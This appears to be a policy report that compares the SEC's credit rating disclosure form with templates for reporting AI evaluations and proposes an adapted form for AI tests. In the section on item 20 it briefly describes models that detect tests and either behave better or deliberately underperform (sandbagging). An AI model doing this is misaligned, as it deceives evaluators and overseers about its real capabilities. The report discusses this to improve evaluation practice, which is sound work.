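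Between February and July 2011, S&P told investors that its ratings of eight commercial mortgage-backed securities followed specified, conservative criteria (National Mortgage Professional, *SEC Reaches Agreement With S&P on Misleading CMBS Ratings*). It had actually used a different method for six final ratings and two preliminary ones. When S&P settled the case in January 2015, the SEC's head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, accused it of "loosening its rating criteria to obtain business" (SEC, 2015). The same press release describes the actions against S&P as the SEC's first enforcement actions against a major ratings firm.

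For this conduct, S&P paid a $35 million penalty, gave up $7 million in gains and interest, and accepted a one-year suspension from rating such securities, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal commentary website. Related SEC orders and settlements with New York and Massachusetts brought the total to $77 million, according to Mondaq. S&P admitted certain facts but did not admit breaking securities law, according to another JD Supra article.

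The form played no part in this case because the ratings date from four years before it became compulsory. It probably would not have warned investors. S&P would have had to state which version of its methodology it used, but if it had named the 2009 criteria, the entry would have looked normal. Someone had to see the calculations to discover the mismatch. But the form would have given the SEC a specific false statement for each rating, along with a signed attestation, which would have made a case easier to prove.

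In October 2015 the SEC brought a case against DBRS, which had not monitored its existing ratings as it had described. A description of future monitoring is even harder for a reader to check, because it can be accurate when the agency publishes it and become false later.

### What the form costs

The SEC's 2014 estimate of $196.8 million a year for the whole industry is a forecast, which the SEC made by pricing the agencies' working hours and adding outside costs. Ten agencies had about 2.4 million ratings outstanding at the time, so the estimate comes to roughly $81 a year per rating. The cost of a single form could be quite different, since an agency prepares one only when it takes a rating action. By comparison, the SEC expected its rule on the consistent use of rating symbols to cost the industry about $142,000 a year.

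Two notices from June 2026 give much smaller figures, but neither covers the form that accompanies each credit rating under Rule 17g-7. PRIA's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026), from a website that summarises US regulations, lists both. One concerns record-keeping under Rule 17g-2, which takes 11 agencies a total of about 3,883 hours a year. The other covers Rule 17g-1 and Form NRSRO, at about 2,300 hours and $4,840 a year. Agencies use Form NRSRO to register, but its name makes it easy to confuse with the credit rating form. Citing these figures as the current burden of rating disclosures would greatly understate it.

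The SEC accepted that drafting and reviewing the forms could delay new ratings or lead agencies to take fewer rating actions. It also saw that agencies might improve their methods more slowly, because each change could force them to revise their standard passages. The form could also weaken competition, because smaller agencies have fewer ratings over which to spread the fixed costs.

### Stock wording and the value of a record

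Critics of the form predicted that agencies would fill it with stock wording, and the SEC conceded that standardised language could limit its benefits. The problem affects some items more than others. The SEC described items such as the version of the methodology and who paid for the rating as relatively straightforward because they are mainly factual. Others, such as how far the rating could move and which assumptions matter most, may need additional analysis for each rating.

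The Japan Credit Rating Agency's form for Toyoda Gosei fits this pattern, giving exact dates for its methodologies but only general remarks about its assumptions. One form is not enough to tell how common this is, but the pattern is likely to appear elsewhere because stock wording saves work and is safer. An agency can be proved wrong if it forecasts the borrower's profit margin, but not if it only warns that the data may contain errors.

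The SEC considered a standard form with boxes to fill in, which would have made entries easier to find and compare. It decided against this because boxes might lead agencies to give answers that were less thorough and less suited to their own methods. But judging by the Toyoda Gosei form, letting agencies write at length does not ensure that they write anything specific.

Evidence on how many people read the forms is scarce. DBRS complained that investors got little value from the forerunner of item 14, citing feedback from institutional clients and usage data from its website. But DBRS had an interest in ending a costly requirement, and its complaint does not cover the other items.

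A more basic criticism is that issuers still pay for most ratings and choose who provides them. The form discloses the payment but doesn't remove the incentive it creates. It also misses conflicts that don't involve a payment for services. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, whose research Partnoy cites, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P and Fitch to companies in which its two largest shareholders had important investments. The SEC's inspectors also found that a larger agency had issued an unsolicited rating to win market share. A true entry stating that no one had paid for that rating could make it look more independent than it was.

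Defenders value the form as a record that inspectors and courts can hold an agency to. Better Markets, an advocacy group, told the SEC that the signed attestation would increase accountability. A.M. Best, an agency that specialises in insurers, replied that its rating committees already signed internal forms, which SEC staff could see at any time. This objection is fair with regard to inspectors, but investors cannot see an internal form or rely on it in a dispute.

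The record has had limited force in court. The Dodd-Frank Act removed an exemption that had protected registered agencies from liability as experts for false statements in the documents used to sell securities. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in those documents. The SEC responded by allowing issuers of asset-backed securities to leave the ratings out, first temporarily and then indefinitely. Partnoy found no major new lawsuits against the big agencies after the Act.

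Agencies have also argued, with some success, that ratings are opinions and so protected as free speech. This defence is weaker when the disputed statement is a specific fact, such as which formula an agency used. In a lawsuit over Cheyne Finance, a 2005 investment vehicle, some of the most damaging evidence came from inside the agencies. S&P's lead analyst had written of the numbers behind the ratings that "there is no science behind it". The court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the agencies had not believed their own ratings. A published form is most useful in such a case if it contains a definite claim that internal documents can contradict.

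### Lessons for designing a form

A useful entry could turn out to be false. The designer should ask for a version number, formula or figure wherever one exists, and reject answers that would be equally true of any other result. Factual items can go in boxes, but matters of judgement need free text with at least one example specific to the case.

The form should require an agency to state explicitly whether it departed from its published method. This would cover both S&P's undisclosed change and the ratings that differed from an agency's own model. An inspector can test an answer of "no" only with the calculations and inputs, so agencies should have to keep the records behind each entry. Descriptions of future monitoring also need to be checked later.

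A question about conflicts of interest should cover ownership and the pursuit of future business as well as payment. Inspectors should name anyone whose disclosures prove false, so that readers can adjust how much they trust each party's forms.

Because many people will use only the headline result, any limitation that could change their decision should appear next to it, not only on a later page. It also makes sense to start with few items and measure which ones people use. The SEC introduced the whole form at once. If it had started with only some classes of ratings, it could have compared ratings with and without the form.

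## Existing templates for AI evaluations and how far reports meet them

AI evaluators have no compulsory form like the one for credit ratings, but researchers and government institutes have written several voluntary templates. These go back to the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) explains why the original format is no longer enough. It predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests. It also does not require developers to link each ability they claim to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method, so they can follow it and still publish little more than a percentage.

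### STREAM and dangerous capabilities

STREAM, short for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is much more detailed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, for example to make a weapon. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a model report, and outsiders can use it to judge one. Its criteria fall into six groups:

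| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would confirm or rule out a worrying capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and how the developer checked the grading |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for getting the model's best performance |
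| Model performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation of results | The overall conclusion about risk, what would prove it wrong, predictions for the near future, the time available to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

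Readers need to know about the safeguards because a low score may mean that the model does not know the answer, or that it knows the answer but refuses to give it. In the second case, someone who bypasses the safeguards could still get the answer.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. They recommend that the model report then include a statement from that body.

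STREAM concerns the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test.

### Scoring three model reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to three model reports from earlier that year: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A report partially satisfies a criterion if it includes every element that STREAM lists as the minimum. To satisfy it fully, the report must also include all or most of the elements listed for full credit. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. At most 23 applied to any test in the comparison.

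For most tests, two of the three analysts graded the report independently, and then all three discussed the differences. They settled a few by majority vote. They also sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Opus 4 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report 5 of 19 for its best-documented test.

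The reports had different strengths. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which concerns problems in laboratory work, but only Google gave confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. If we take the best grade from any report on each criterion, the three together fully satisfied 8 of 23 criteria and partially satisfied another 8. Developers could therefore make up much of the shortfall by adopting one another's reporting practices.

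None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, which matters a great deal when judging the danger.

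Missing details can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%. The equal scores suggest that o3 was no better, but when SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after the o3 report came out.

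In the second case, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of these comparisons favours the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Even so, learning that a model beats experts on several tests is far more alarming than learning that it is somewhat better than its predecessor.

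The counts measure quality only roughly. A partial answer gets the same credit as a full one, and omitting a prediction about future models lowers the count as much as omitting a human comparison. The totals also appear to include the five criteria on interpretation, which apply to a model report as a whole. If so, a weak concluding section lowers the count for every test in the report.

Reed and colleagues deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so the industry average was probably lower. However, all three reports predate STREAM, and the analysts had helped write the standard they applied. The comparison also doesn't measure how well developers report their tests today.

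### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two other templates have confusingly similar names. An EvalCard, proposed in November 2025, is a short summary of all published test results for one model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, such as text or images, followed by a row for each benchmark. Each row gives the ability tested, the scoring method and the score, with separate columns for zero-shot prompts (which contain no worked examples) and other prompts. Safety tests and outside risk assessments have their own sections.

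Dhar and colleagues based the framework on a review of 68 papers. They want the cards to be easy to write, read and find. They also want developers to publish a procedure for challenging a result, with a team responsible for replying and a timeline for decisions.

They tried out the format by filling in cards for three models from public documents:

- The developers of OLMo 2 had published only an average score, 80.6, for six sets of safety questions. Five scores of 95 and one of 9 would give almost the same average, so the model could have a serious weakness that the figure hides.
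- The release blog for Qwen3 stated that training had covered 119 languages, but not which of them the developers had tested. Dhar and colleagues had to look up the languages in each benchmark, and arrived at 63. They found no specific safety tests.
- For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the scoring method or the type of prompt behind any of the 13 scores. Google mentioned an internal safety review but did not publish its findings.

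When Dhar and colleagues did not know the type of prompt, they entered the score on the EvalCard under "alternative prompting". A reader who sees only the card could easily take this for a fact about the test. A template needs an "unknown" option that readers cannot confuse with an answer. The EvalCard also has no column for the number of questions or the uncertainty of the score, and Dhar and colleagues have not yet tested it with users.

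*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) followed in June. It describes software that gathers published results using a shared data format called Every Eval Ever, combines them with information about the models and benchmarks, and displays what is missing. The software does not depend on developers to fill in another form.

Many benchmarks have several parts and several scoring methods, so the name alone may not identify a score. Evaluation Cards therefore give each score a path with up to five levels:

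1. The family of related benchmarks.
2. The composite, a named collection that combines several benchmarks.
3. The benchmark itself.
4. The split, which is one part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions.
5. The metric, which is the scoring rule.

For example, a developer might claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The path shows that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported this score, and that it measures the model's accuracy only on the advanced-math split of the MATH-500 benchmark, not on everything called MATH.

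The path has no level for the harness, so GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, would have the same path. Readers would need the card's four "signals" to see why they differ:

- Reproducibility concerns whether someone else could run the test again. The software looks for the model's temperature (how random its answers are) and the maximum length of its output. For agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps, it also looks for the harness, the plan and the limits on the run. It does not look for other details that can matter, such as the hardware.
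- Reporting completeness is the share of 28 fields that contain information about the benchmark, including its goals, scoring and known limitations. A benchmark can have a high score here and still be a bad test.
- Provenance covers who reported the result and the known risks of the benchmark. The software relies on the reporting party's own description of its relationship to the developer.
- Comparability flags scores that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or reporting parties, and lists the settings that differ. The threshold is the same for every test and takes no account of chance.

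The comparability signal should flag the gap between Astra's two scores, but it can explain the gap only if someone has recorded both harnesses.

Readers can choose between a research view, which lists the missing settings, and a plain-language summary. Neither includes a grade or pass mark. Reuel and colleagues want to show omissions and leave the judgement to the reader.

### The audit of public results

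Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

To calculate this figure, they grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric path, which gave 50,461 combinations. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the fields in the reproducibility signal. Including combinations with only one missing field makes little difference, because the maximum output length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%, so at least 93% lacked both.

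The figure describes the records in a database built partly from scraped leaderboards. If a developer gives the temperature in the appendix of a PDF, it may never reach the database. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Developers may well publish less, but the zero could also mean that the database took in their scores without the accompanying text.

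The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. The database had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so it probably had none for the median benchmark. That benchmark's makers may have documented it thoroughly in a paper that the software did not use. The low score is therefore better evidence that the information is hard to find in one place than that little of it exists.

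Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had a result from only one party. That party was not always the developer. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of agentic benchmarks, 12.5% of general ones and 0.8% of safety ones. Other evaluators may also have run the same tests but kept the results private or published them somewhere the database does not cover. Every pair counts equally, so a result for an obscure model affects the figure as much as one for a model with millions of users.

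In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations reported on the same metric (51.9%), their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, especially on short tests. Only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party had a gap that large, so anyone who quotes the 51.9% figure should mention how few groups it covers.

The audit found that evaluators rarely publish enough about how they prompted and configured the model, and so did Reed and colleagues. The two studies together are more convincing than either alone because the audit covers a very large number of results without a close reading of any report, while Reed and colleagues read three reports closely.

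### Guidance from governments

The main US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

In January 2026 the centre released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. Its main audience is technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft concentrates on what models can do. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST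 to give more weight to reliability, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough.

The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version. A July 2026 guide by a group of government bodies still links to the January draft. On 24 November the centre invited comments on another draft, SP 2400-801, which concerns "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. The deadline is 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and neither document is a finished US standard.

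NIST is also working on a standard for documenting datasets and models. When it published an outline in September 2025, it had not decided how to include information about tests. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) invited suggestions on this and on which parts of the templates should be compulsory for those who follow the standard.

The July guide, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It is written for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and does not cover how to interpret results. One recommendation useful for reporting is that evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring during a test should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.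 Otherwise, readers see only the final version and cannot tell how much of the score came from the adjustments.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed a minimum list for the same network that applies to any kind of evaluation. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department, evaluators should disclose at least five things:

1. Intent: the question the test addresses and the situations to which the result applies.
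2. Method: what the test measures, how it does so, and why this suits the purpose.
3. Model specification: the model or system under test, its version and its settings.
4. Limits: the uncertainty of the result, possible errors, and where the result may not apply.
5. Conflicts of interest: the evaluator's relationship with the company that developed or uses the model.

The institute wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. It also wants evaluators to describe their test data, including the languages and the date of creation. The date matters because some correct answers change over time, such as who is prime minister of Canada. If a second model grades the answers, evaluators should identify that model and its prompt, and disclose to what extent people checked its grades.

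The list is short enough for any evaluator to follow, but its brevity also makes it easy to satisfy with stock wording. An evaluator could write "results may not generalise to other settings" under the fourth point in every report, much as rating agencies warn that their data may contain errors. The institute cautions against the opposite problem, that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or hold back new methods.

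ISED also refers evaluators to a report template from the US centre, and expects more evaluators to use such templates. The centre's own reports are a useful guide to layout. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a section near the front on its aims and sources, which include the centre's own tests and results reported by the developer. It puts the benchmark descriptions and test set-up in an appendix, so a busy reader can go straight to the findings and the technical details are still in the same document.

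### Choosing a template

The templates overlap, but each leaves out questions that another one covers:

| Question | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards (four signals) | Canadian list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the test for? | Yes | Names the ability | Yes | Yes |
| How does the scoring work? | Yes, in detail | Names the metric | Yes | Yes |
| How did the evaluator set up the model? | Yes | Prompts only | Basic settings | Yes |
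| How uncertain is the score? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| How well do people do? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who ran the test? | No | Outside risk assessments only | Yes | Yes, with conflicts of interest |
| What would prove the conclusion wrong? | Yes | No | No | No |

STREAM is the best choice for a chemical or biological benchmark, especially if the result will influence a decision to release a model. Most of its criteria also make sense for cybersecurity benchmarks. But they do not cover who paid for the test or who ran it, so a developer should add the Canadian disclosure on conflicts of interest. Another template, Audit Cards, covers the circumstances of an evaluation in more detail, including its resources and independent review.

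An EvalCard suits a developer who wants to give customers an overview of a model, provided it links to fuller reports. Evaluation Cards are more useful to someone comparing scores from several sources, such as a journalist or a government buyer. Because the software works from published information, it can point out a missing detail but not supply it.

NIST AI 800-2 is a better starting point than any of the reporting templates for a team that still has to plan its benchmark test, because the team cannot later report details such as the number of attempts or the exact prompts if it did not record them. The Canadian list is the most practical option for tests without a benchmark, such as an expert trying to break into a browser with a model's help.

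STREAM, EvalCards and the Canadian list have no equivalent of item 9 of the credit rating form, where an agency compares the quality of its information with what it has for similar ratings. An evaluator could complete any of the three without revealing that it had far less time or access than usual.

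## Adapting the credit rating form to AI evaluations

A form for AI evaluations needs fields for prompts, tools and safeguards, which the credit rating form lacks, and an equivalent of that form's item 9, on the quality of information, which most of the AI templates lack.

### What others have taken from credit ratings

Researchers have compared AI evaluators with rating agencies before, but mainly to decide which institutions should do the evaluating. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set safety goals and make AI companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The paper treats the rating agencies as a warning about such arrangements. Governments need the budget and independence to supervise private regulators, which may otherwise compete by lowering their standards. Governments should also stop a few firms from dominating the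 market. They must also be able to carry out a threat to withdraw a licence, which was hard with the rating agencies because so many financial rules relied on their ratings.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems, including the monitoring of financial securities, to work out which AI tests a government should run itself. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites credit rating agencies as a precedent for "evaluator capture", in which evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they test and their results become less informative.

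Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that standardised information would help insurers, auditors, buyers and investors deal with AI risk. The information they want standardised includes data acquisition, energy use, computing power and adversarial testing. Most of this describes a company or a model rather than the evidence behind a single result.

Nobody appears to have published an item-by-item adaptation of the credit rating form for AI evaluations. The adapted form below is original to this report, and no evaluator has tried it yet.

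### The adapted form

The first 15 items keep their numbers from the credit rating form, with the paragraph letters from the eCFR text in brackets. New items start at 16, so no number refers to different items in the two forms. The adapted form omits item 14, which leaves 19 items and a signed statement.

| Item | Credit rating form | Decision | Adapted form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | The rating and what it applies to | Changed | The score, the test, the date, who ran it, and another score for comparison | A rating has a place on a known scale, but a score means little without its test. |
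| 2 (B) | Version of the methodology | Changed | Versions of the benchmark and harness, and any departure from the published method | A change to either can produce a very different score for the same model. |
| 3 (C) | Main assumptions and principles | Kept | Why the test measures the ability or risk in question | Readers need the reasoning that connects a score to a claim. |
| 4 (D) | Limitations and excluded risks | Kept | Risks, uses, languages and conditions outside the test | Readers may assume that a result covers more than it does. |
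| 5 (E) | Reliability of the data and limits on access | Kept | Faulty test items, missing records, and access the evaluator lacked | Each of these can make a result less reliable. |
| 6 (F) | Outside due diligence | Changed | Any check of the test or result by someone other than the evaluator | AI has no standard equivalent of a loan review, so the item must cover any kind of check. |
| 7 (G) | Payment reports used for monitoring | Changed | Usage and incident data used to follow up the result | These data show how a model behaves after the test, as payment reports do for loans. |
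| 8 (H) | Types of data | Kept | Test items, model outputs, logs and developer's statements, with the source of each | Readers can see how much of the evidence came from an interested party. |
| 9 (I) | Quality of information compared with similar ratings | Changed | Whether the information was adequate, and how it compares with that behind similar evaluations | A comparison alone can hide a weakness that all such evaluations share. |
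| 10 (J) | Conflicts of interest | Changed | Payment, ownership, other business, and dependence on the developer for access | An evaluator who takes no fee may still need the developer's goodwill. |
| 11 (K) | Potential volatility | Changed | Variation between runs and settings, and changes that would make the result out of date | Scores vary by chance, and developers often update their models. |
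| 12 (L) | Past performance and expected default | Changed | How the evaluator's earlier results held up | Most AI risks have no equivalent of default. |
| 13 (M) | The five assumptions that matter most | Kept | Up to five assumptions or choices that would most change the conclusion, with their effects | A reader who disagrees with a choice can see how much it matters. |
| 14 (N) | Promises to investors in asset-backed securities | Dropped | None | An evaluation has no loan pool behind it and gives readers no contractual remedy. |
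| 15 ((a)(2)) | Due diligence certifications | Changed | The outside checker's own report | Readers can compare it with the evaluator's summary in item 6. |
| 16 | None | New | Exact model version, and how many other versions the developer tried on the test | Developers can test many versions and publish the best score. |
| 17 | None | New | Elicitation effort | A weak effort can make a capable model look harmless. |
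| 18 | None | New | Safeguards active during the test | A refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. |
| 19 | None | New | Contamination: what the evaluator knows about test items in the training data | A model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. |
| 20 | None | New | Signs that the model recognised the test | A model may behave differently when it detects a test. |
| Signed statement | Independence of the rating | Changed | Independence, and the accuracy and completeness of the entries | A person can truthfully claim independence for a badly documented result. |

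Item 1 ties the result to the system the evaluator tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same for the licensed, independent bodies that several US states are planning or have begun to set up. Each finding would apply only to a recorded version, purpose and set of conditions, and a company could not extend it to a whole family of models. The paper also proposes a public statement for every evaluation, with required sections on scope, overall result and limitations. The adapted form could serve as that statement, although the paper's proposal was not designed around the credit rating form.

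Many evaluators will have to write "none" for item 7. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the organisations using an AI system hold most of the information about how it works in practice, and that often nobody collects it. The item is still useful because it shows readers whether anyone is following up the result.

Item 9 combines the US comparison with the absolute judgement that the European Union requires. Unlike an agency in the EU, an AI evaluator needs to be able to call its information unsatisfactory and still publish. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a four-level scale whose lowest rating means the evaluator had inadequate access. If access is inadequate at any stage of a system's development or use, the whole system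 gets that rating. This rule is strict, but it prevents an evaluator from using good access at other stages to offset a serious gap.

The signed statement covers both the entries and the evaluator's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. It suggests signatures for AI audits partly because a lead auditor might otherwise lend their name to a subcontractor's work.

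### The five new items

A rating agency studies a borrower as it is, but an AI evaluator has to choose a version of the model and set it up before testing it. Items 16 to 18 record those choices.

For item 16, the model's name is not enough, because developers may test several versions under one name. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites research by Singh and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. The best score can rise even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck and the developer can pick the highest. Borrowers can similarly ask several agencies for a rating and use the best one, but the agencies all rate the same borrower.

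A reader also needs to know whether customers get the version that the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check this, including whether the configuration is the same.

The form has a separate item for elicitation because an evaluator can put little effort into it and still report every setting accurately. If an expert spends two days improving the prompts and tools for one model but only an hour on those for another, the scores are hard to compare even if the final settings are public.

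The item on safeguards needs precise terms. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) criticises companies for using labels such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" without defining them. It proposes that a model tested without safeguards should, at a minimum, comply with every request it is able to carry out. It also argues that results with safeguards and results without them are each incomplete alone. If a model completes 5% of dangerous tasks with its safeguards and 70% without them, the lower figure describes what an ordinary user might get from the model, and the higher figure describes what it could do if the safeguards fail or someone steals it.

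Contamination has only a loose parallel in finance. A borrower can make its accounts look better, but it can't memorise the agency's questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. Auditors can also add "canary" data, distinctive material that can later help show whether a model was trained on the test. The developers' commitment is AI testing's closest equivalent to the sellers' promises under the old item 14, but it belongs in item 19 because it concerns contamination.

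A model that recognises a test may follow its instructions more carefully than usual, which makes it look better behaved than it is. It may also deliberately do badly to avoid crossing a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look less capable than it is. Both effects make the model look safer. Under item 20, an evaluator should report whether anyone looked for signs that the model recognised the test, and what they found. Otherwise, readers could assume that someone checked and found nothing.

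### Checking results without defaults

A credit rating is a claim about an event that investors can observe. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) treats the top rating as a claim that a security will have no credit event, such as a default, during a fixed period. If the claimed reliability is 99.99%, about one in 10,000 such securities should fail in that period. Investors can also check a plain ranking of borrowers by seeing whether those with lower ratings default more often.

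Most conclusions about serious AI risks cannot be checked against later outcomes the way credit ratings can be checked against defaults. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model would not help a beginner make a biological weapon. If no attack follows, the evaluator may have been right, but it is also possible that nobody tried or that the safeguards worked. If there is an attack, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model made the difference. There is also no fixed period after which the conclusion can be judged, and no large group of similar cases from which to calculate how often such conclusions are wrong.

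Item 12 therefore replaces default statistics with a record of how the evaluator's earlier results held up. The record includes repeat tests by other people, later tests of the same ability, corrections, and incidents that contradicted a result. For example, SecureBio's later, harder virology test showed a difference between o3 and o1, which had scored level on the easier version.

The entry must also give the number of unchecked results. An evaluator with 40 published results and no known errors has a good record if others have repeated 30 of those results, but almost no record if nobody has repeated any.

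Repeating an evaluation is a weaker test than default statistics, because it can confirm that a model scores 40% but not that a model with that score is safe to release. Forecasts of the kind that STREAM asks for can help a little if they are specific. For example, readers can check a forecast that the developer's next model will score above 60% within a year. Where a result has an observable outcome, the evaluator should compare the two. A company that buys a model to answer customer enquiries, for instance, can count the wrong answers and compare them with the test result.

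### Comparing results without a common scale

The US rule can require comparable entries in items 11 to 13 because an agency can rate a company bond and a mortgage security on the same scale. AI evaluations have no common scale, so a score of 60% on a set of puzzle games cannot be compared with a score of 60% on a virology test.

Some projects have tried to create a shared scale. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" by their percentage of unsafe responses. Four of the five grades are relative to a reference. "Good", for example, means a system does about as well as the reference, so readers need to know how safe the reference is. The grades also cover only the hazards in this benchmark.

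Combining several benchmarks requires further choices. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a website that turns benchmark results into risk ratings and lets users choose how much a model's capability counts towards its rating, and whether to look at its average or worst-case behaviour. Changing the weight given to capability can substantially change the ratings and the order of the models. Users can see this effect on the website, but they could not see it from a printed grade.

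The adapted form therefore has no overall grade. Instead, evaluators add a comparison score to item 1 to help readers interpret the result, such as the score of human experts, an earlier model under the same settings, or random guessing. On a test with four answer choices per question, a model that scores 27% has barely done better than chance. Entries under items 11 and 13 should be comparable between results on the same test and give effects in the units of the score. For Astra, evaluators could report under item 13 that changing the harness at maximum effort raised the score by 36 points.

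### Separate entries for developers and third parties

A developer's own report is more like a prospectus, the document a company publishes when it sells securities, than a credit rating. The report and the prospectus can both be accurate and detailed, but the company that writes each one wants to sell something and decides how to present the information. The adapted form can include developers' results as long as readers can't mistake them for independent ones.

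Auditors already classify testers by their relationship to the company being audited. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. A second-party audit is done by a customer or someone the customer hires, and a third-party audit is done by an outsider who is supposed to be independent. People disagree about how to classify a consultant paid by the audited company. The adapted form treats such a consultant as a third party, but item 10 shows who paid, so readers can tell a hired consultant from a publicly funded institute.

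The name of a test can also mislead readers about who produced a result. Raji and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. A hurried reader could mistake this for the ACLU's own finding. Item 1 should therefore name whoever ran the test, even if someone else designed it.

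Several entries need different information from developers and third parties:

| Item | Developer's own result | Third-party result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Result | "Reported by the developer" next to the score | The evaluator's name next to the score |
| 5: Reliability and access | Relevant runs or records that the developer left out | Information the evaluator requested but did not get |
| 10: Conflicts of interest | Whether the testers also trained the model or stood to gain from its release | Payment, terms of access, and any power the developer had over publication |
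| 16: Model version | Whether customers get the tested version | Whether the evaluator could confirm which version it tested |
| Signed statement | A responsible person at the developer | A responsible person at the evaluator, and one at the developer for facts that only it can know |

The two signatures matter because a third-party evaluator usually can't verify what was in the training data. If only the evaluator signed, it would have to leave out such facts or take responsibility for claims it could not check.

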